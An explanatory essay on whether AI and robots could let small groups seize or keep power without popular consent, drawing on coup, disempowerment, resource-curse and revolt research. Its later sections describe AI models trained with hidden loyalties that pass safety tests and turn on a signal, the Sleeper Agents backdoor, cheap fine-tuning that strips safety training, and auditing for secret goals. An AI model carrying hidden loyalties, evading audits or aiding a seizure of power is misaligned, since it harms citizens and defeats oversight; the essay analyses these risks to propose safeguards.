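Ruling another country takes more than defeating its army. The United States won most of its battles in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not keep either government it supported in power. Its 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommends at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. A country of 100 million people would need 2 million, far more than the United States could send abroad. Epoch AI considers it plausible that humanoid robot production will reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, factories could make 2 million robots in two to five months, but nobody has yet built a humanoid that can do the work of a soldier or police officer.

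Conquest has often brought in less than the conqueror expected. Harrison notes that in the Second World War, incomes fell wherever the Axis powers took over, and it became harder to extract resources. An occupier that needs farmers and factory workers depends on some cooperation from them. One with enough robots could run captured mines and power stations itself, so local people could no longer resist by refusing to work.

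## Could a small group rule once machines replace workers and soldiers?

A small group could rule without much popular support if machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials and obeyed only that group. No government has such machines yet. Rulers still need millions of people to earn taxable incomes, run offices and carry weapons, and those people can refuse. Evidence from oil states suggests that an established democracy can usually survive when its government relies less on taxing its citizens. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, so they are a poor guide to a country where machines do that work.

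### How people bargain by refusing

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. The heads of the army, the KGB and the interior ministry all took part, but the special forces who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to pay for schools, since educated people earn more. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated workers also helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. A government must also avoid harming the groups its soldiers and police come from, because those soldiers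 and police may overthrow it or let others do so. Officials can also use their own judgement when they apply the law.

AI could greatly reduce the number of people a dictator needs. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people. If one chip could replace 16 office workers, as in Binder's central estimate, fewer than 6,000 chips could do all the Stasi's desk work. If each worker took 100 times as much compute to replace, the same work would take about 570,000 chips, or 3% of the compute that buyers had acquired by the end of 2025. Arresting people would still take police officers or robots.

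### How AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier.

A leader could replace officers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Plotters today have to recruit others, any of whom might give them away. If a coup needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of betraying it, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If AI systems reduce the number of people needed to three, the chance is about 86%.

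The head of an AI company could also train systems to be secretly loyal to him. A military robot might pass every safety test and then turn on the government when he gave a signal. If AI systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so an army's robots could be loyal to him before the army ordered them.

Finally, a small group could keep the best AI for itself. It would then have better cyber attacks, weapons designs, strategy and propaganda than anyone trying to stop it.

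With these advantages, the plotters could take over a country's armed forces, or build enough robots and weapons of their own to defeat them. An elected leader could instead weaken courts, elections and the press step by step, using AI to replace officials who objected. This route is the hardest to recognise, because each step might look like ordinary politics.

A military coup of this kind requires armed forces that can fight without people. Even Russia's drone force depends on human soldiers, any of whom could refuse an order. But the plotters might need only enough robots to hold the capital while human soldiers waited to see who would win.

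### How people could lose power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. A ministry might let AI decide benefit claims because AI is faster and cheaper than staff. Politicians might then use AI to draft laws, and judges might use it to interpret them. Each government would feel pressure to go further, because rivals that automated more would have stronger economies and armies.

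Elections could continue throughout this process, but voters would find it harder to understand what their government was doing, and a government that needed them less would lose less by ignoring them. Politicians might also lose influence, since they would depend on AI systems whose work they could not check, and eventually there might be no human ruler.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society would not necessarily correct another. If companies replaced most workers and the government taxed the companies to support everyone, people would keep their incomes. But this would create a political problem, because people would depend on the state for those incomes while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

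This account relies on reasoning about incentives and has little data to support it. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep some bargaining power. A slow change also gives voters time to object while governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so people might object too late.

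Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower economic argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI to oil. A government that earns its money from oil gains little by educating its people, and the same would be true of one that earned its money from AI companies. Companies that no longer hired people would also have no reason to offer good wages.

| | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment | Intelligence curse |
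|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A few people control AI that others cannot match or inspect | Institutions replace people task by task | States and companies earn their income from AI |
| Who holds power afterwards | The plotters | Perhaps no human | Those who own or tax AI |
| Does anyone have to break the law? | Usually | No | No |
| An early sign | Leaders gain AI systems that nobody else may inspect | Officials can no longer explain decisions | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages |

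The sign in the last column is easy to measure. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But a rise in corporate tax's share of revenue could also mean that voters had won part of the gains from AI. Norway and Saudi Arabia both rely on oil revenue, but only Norway is a democracy.

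### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Countries usually become more democratic as they grow richer, but the oil states of the Middle East mostly have not. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil was the reason. Countries that exported more oil were more authoritarian, including those outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not.

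Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy loyalty, so people demand less from them. These governments can also pay for stronger security forces. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy. The first two explanations apply directly to AI, but the third is less relevant in rich countries, whose people are already educated.

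*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) reaches the opposite conclusion. Comparing a country that has oil and a king with one that has neither does not by itself show that oil prevents democracy. If the first country already had a king a century before anyone found oil there, its history may be the real explanation. Dictatorship can also cause dependence on oil, if the dictator ruins every other industry.

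Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself at different times, using data from 1800 to 2006. This removes the influence of anything constant about a country, such as its geography. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, also found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy.

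Comparing a country before and after it gets oil money can miss the money's effect on its government. If the money keeps in power a dictator who would otherwise have fallen, the country is a dictatorship both before and after. To detect the effect, researchers must estimate what would have happened without oil, usually from similar countries that have none, and their estimate depends on which countries they choose.

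Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hinder democracy only after this change, so an analysis that treats all years since 1800 alike would miss the effect. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the income, and governments that left the profits from AI to private companies would gain less independence from their citizens.

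Later work supports a more limited claim than Ross's original one. In his own review of the research, as summarised in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Oil seems to do much less harm to established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

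Oil may even have helped democracy in Latin America. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. His explanation is that a government with oil money can help the poor without heavily taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy. Income from AI could have the same effect if it went to the government, but not if it went to rich owners of AI companies and the government had to tax them to get it.

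Dictators with similar oil incomes have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI to make revolts much easier to detect and defeat.

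### Why elites gave people the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy arose mainly because elites feared revolt. Industrialisation brought workers together in cities and factories, where they could organise. Elites could calm them with higher wages or welfare, but workers knew that elites might take these back once the danger had passed. The vote was a more credible promise because it gave workers a lasting say over taxes and spending.

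A simplified version of their model shows how automation could change this. Suppose the elite receives a share E of all income and a revolution would destroy a share D. Ordinary people now receive 1 − E, and would receive 1 − D if they revolted and won. If a failed revolt leaves them with nothing, they gain on average by revolting when their chance of success is greater than

(1 − E) / (1 − D)

Suppose ordinary people receive 60% of income, and a revolution would destroy 30%, leaving 70% for them if they win. Revolting is worthwhile only if their chance of success is at least 60/70, or about 86%. If automation cuts their share to 5%, they have less to lose, and the required chance falls to 5/70, or about 7%. A ruler could respond by sharing more income, or by buying enough robot police to push their chance of success below 7%. If robots removed the danger permanently, the elite would no longer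 need to promise people anything and could take away their vote.

The theory explains only some of the history. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) examined countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000, and found that conflict between rich and poor played a role in just over half of the cases. In others, foreign pressure or splits within the elite mattered more. Democracy could therefore survive for reasons unrelated to workers' power, but a ruler who controlled the machines would also have less to fear from a divided elite.

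### Could people still cause enough trouble?

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things. Automation would remove the first kind of power but might increase the second, since AI could help more people make dangerous weapons, such as engineered viruses. They do not want people to blackmail the rich with a virus, but they suggest that a society could deliberately preserve some ways for ordinary people to make themselves heard. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from their work and now get at the gym.

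For people replaced by machines, the ability to destroy is a poor substitute for the ability to go on strike. Workers can stop for a day, see what the employer offers and go back. Releasing a virus is irreversible and would kill many of the people it was meant to help, so few would believe a threat to do it. The people most willing to carry out such a threat would also be the worst representatives of everyone else. A virus could infect the owners of robot soldiers, but it would not affect the robots.

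An automated economy would depend on power stations and data centres that saboteurs could attack. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California and escaped, but the electricity company rerouted power and avoided a blackout. A few saboteurs can do expensive damage without forcing a government to change anything.

Mass protest has a better record, but it often works because soldiers or police refuse to attack the crowd. In 2011, Egypt's largely conscript army would not use mass violence to save President Mubarak, and he resigned. In Bahrain that year, more than 100,000 people protested in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens, but the monarchy survived. Bahrain had recruited many of its police abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help. Police with no ties to the protesters are the closest existing equivalent to robot police. The two countries also differed in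 other ways, including the split between Bahrain's Sunni rulers and its mostly Shia population.

AI already helps governments control protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Those governments still relied on human police to make arrests, so protest could remain a real constraint while AI only identifies people. It would probably lose most of its power once machines could disperse crowds and guard buildings without human help. Trammell and Patel themselves note that a robotic army would make revolutions much easier to suppress.

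Trammell and Patel's case is stronger for a country that remains a democracy. They argue that full automation would make it easier to redistribute income, because the government would no longer need to reward hard work and because people consider income from inherited capital less fair than wages. A capital tax would still be hard to enforce if owners could move their factories abroad. Trammell and Patel also want people to own capital rather than only receive payments, so that both power and income stay widely shared. Such ownership would partly address Kulveit and colleagues' worry about dependence on the state, but only as long as courts and police protect the owners.

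### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks. Some developers already try to do this. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that instructs them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Whoever controls a model can usually remove limits on what it will do. In 2023, researchers broke the safety training of one of OpenAI's models by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A government can also look for another supplier if one refuses its terms. In February 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

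It is also hard to say what a machine should do when the law is in dispute. A president might claim that an election was fraudulent while a court said otherwise. A robot that obeyed the president could help him carry out a coup, but one that decided for itself who was the lawful president would itself have a great deal of power. The simplest rule might be for robots to do nothing until the courts and the legislature agreed, though this could be dangerous during a foreign attack.

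### Dividing control of robot forces

Several institutions could each control some of the robots, as American governors and the president now share control of the National Guard. Suppose a coup needs three of five separate forces, and each commander has a 20% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three join is about 6%, compared with 20% if one commander controls all five. But if all five forces use the same AI model with a hidden loyalty, they could all join at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies.

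Existing rules on force and surveillance offer some protection. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change the directive on its own. A US law from 1878 restricts the use of the federal army for policing, with exceptions such as putting down insurrections. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for serious purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. The ban does not apply to national security.

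### Searching for hidden loyalties

Auditors can sometimes find out what a developer has hidden in a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

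A real plotter would try harder than researchers running an exercise to hide a loyalty, and would not tell auditors that there was something to find. In an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Auditors would need to know what triggers a hidden loyalty, or be able to recognise the loyalty inside the model without triggering it. They would also have to check every update, because someone could add a loyalty after an audit.

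### Sharing ownership of compute

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. These measures would make it harder for one government or company to gain exclusive access. But each additional holder of a powerful model could misuse it or fail to protect it from theft.

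Governments have begun to build public computers for research, but these are small. Britain's most powerful, Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. OpenAI used about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year. Public compute on this scale lets universities study AI, but would not help them resist someone who controlled a large part of the world's chips.

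Public ownership would also give a dangerous amount of power to whoever ran the government. Norwegians own their oil fund together, but none of them can withdraw a share, and parliament decides how much to spend. This works because they can vote parliament out. Giving each citizen a personal share of compute would make it harder for a government to cut people off quietly, but a government with a loyal robot army could still seize the data centres.

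These safeguards are easier to establish while governments still depend on people. A country could therefore automate its tax offices and hospitals first, and keep humans in its police and army until it had tested the audits and divided control of the machines. A foreign military threat would make that delay risky, and a government might cite one even if its real aim was to stop depending on its own soldiers.
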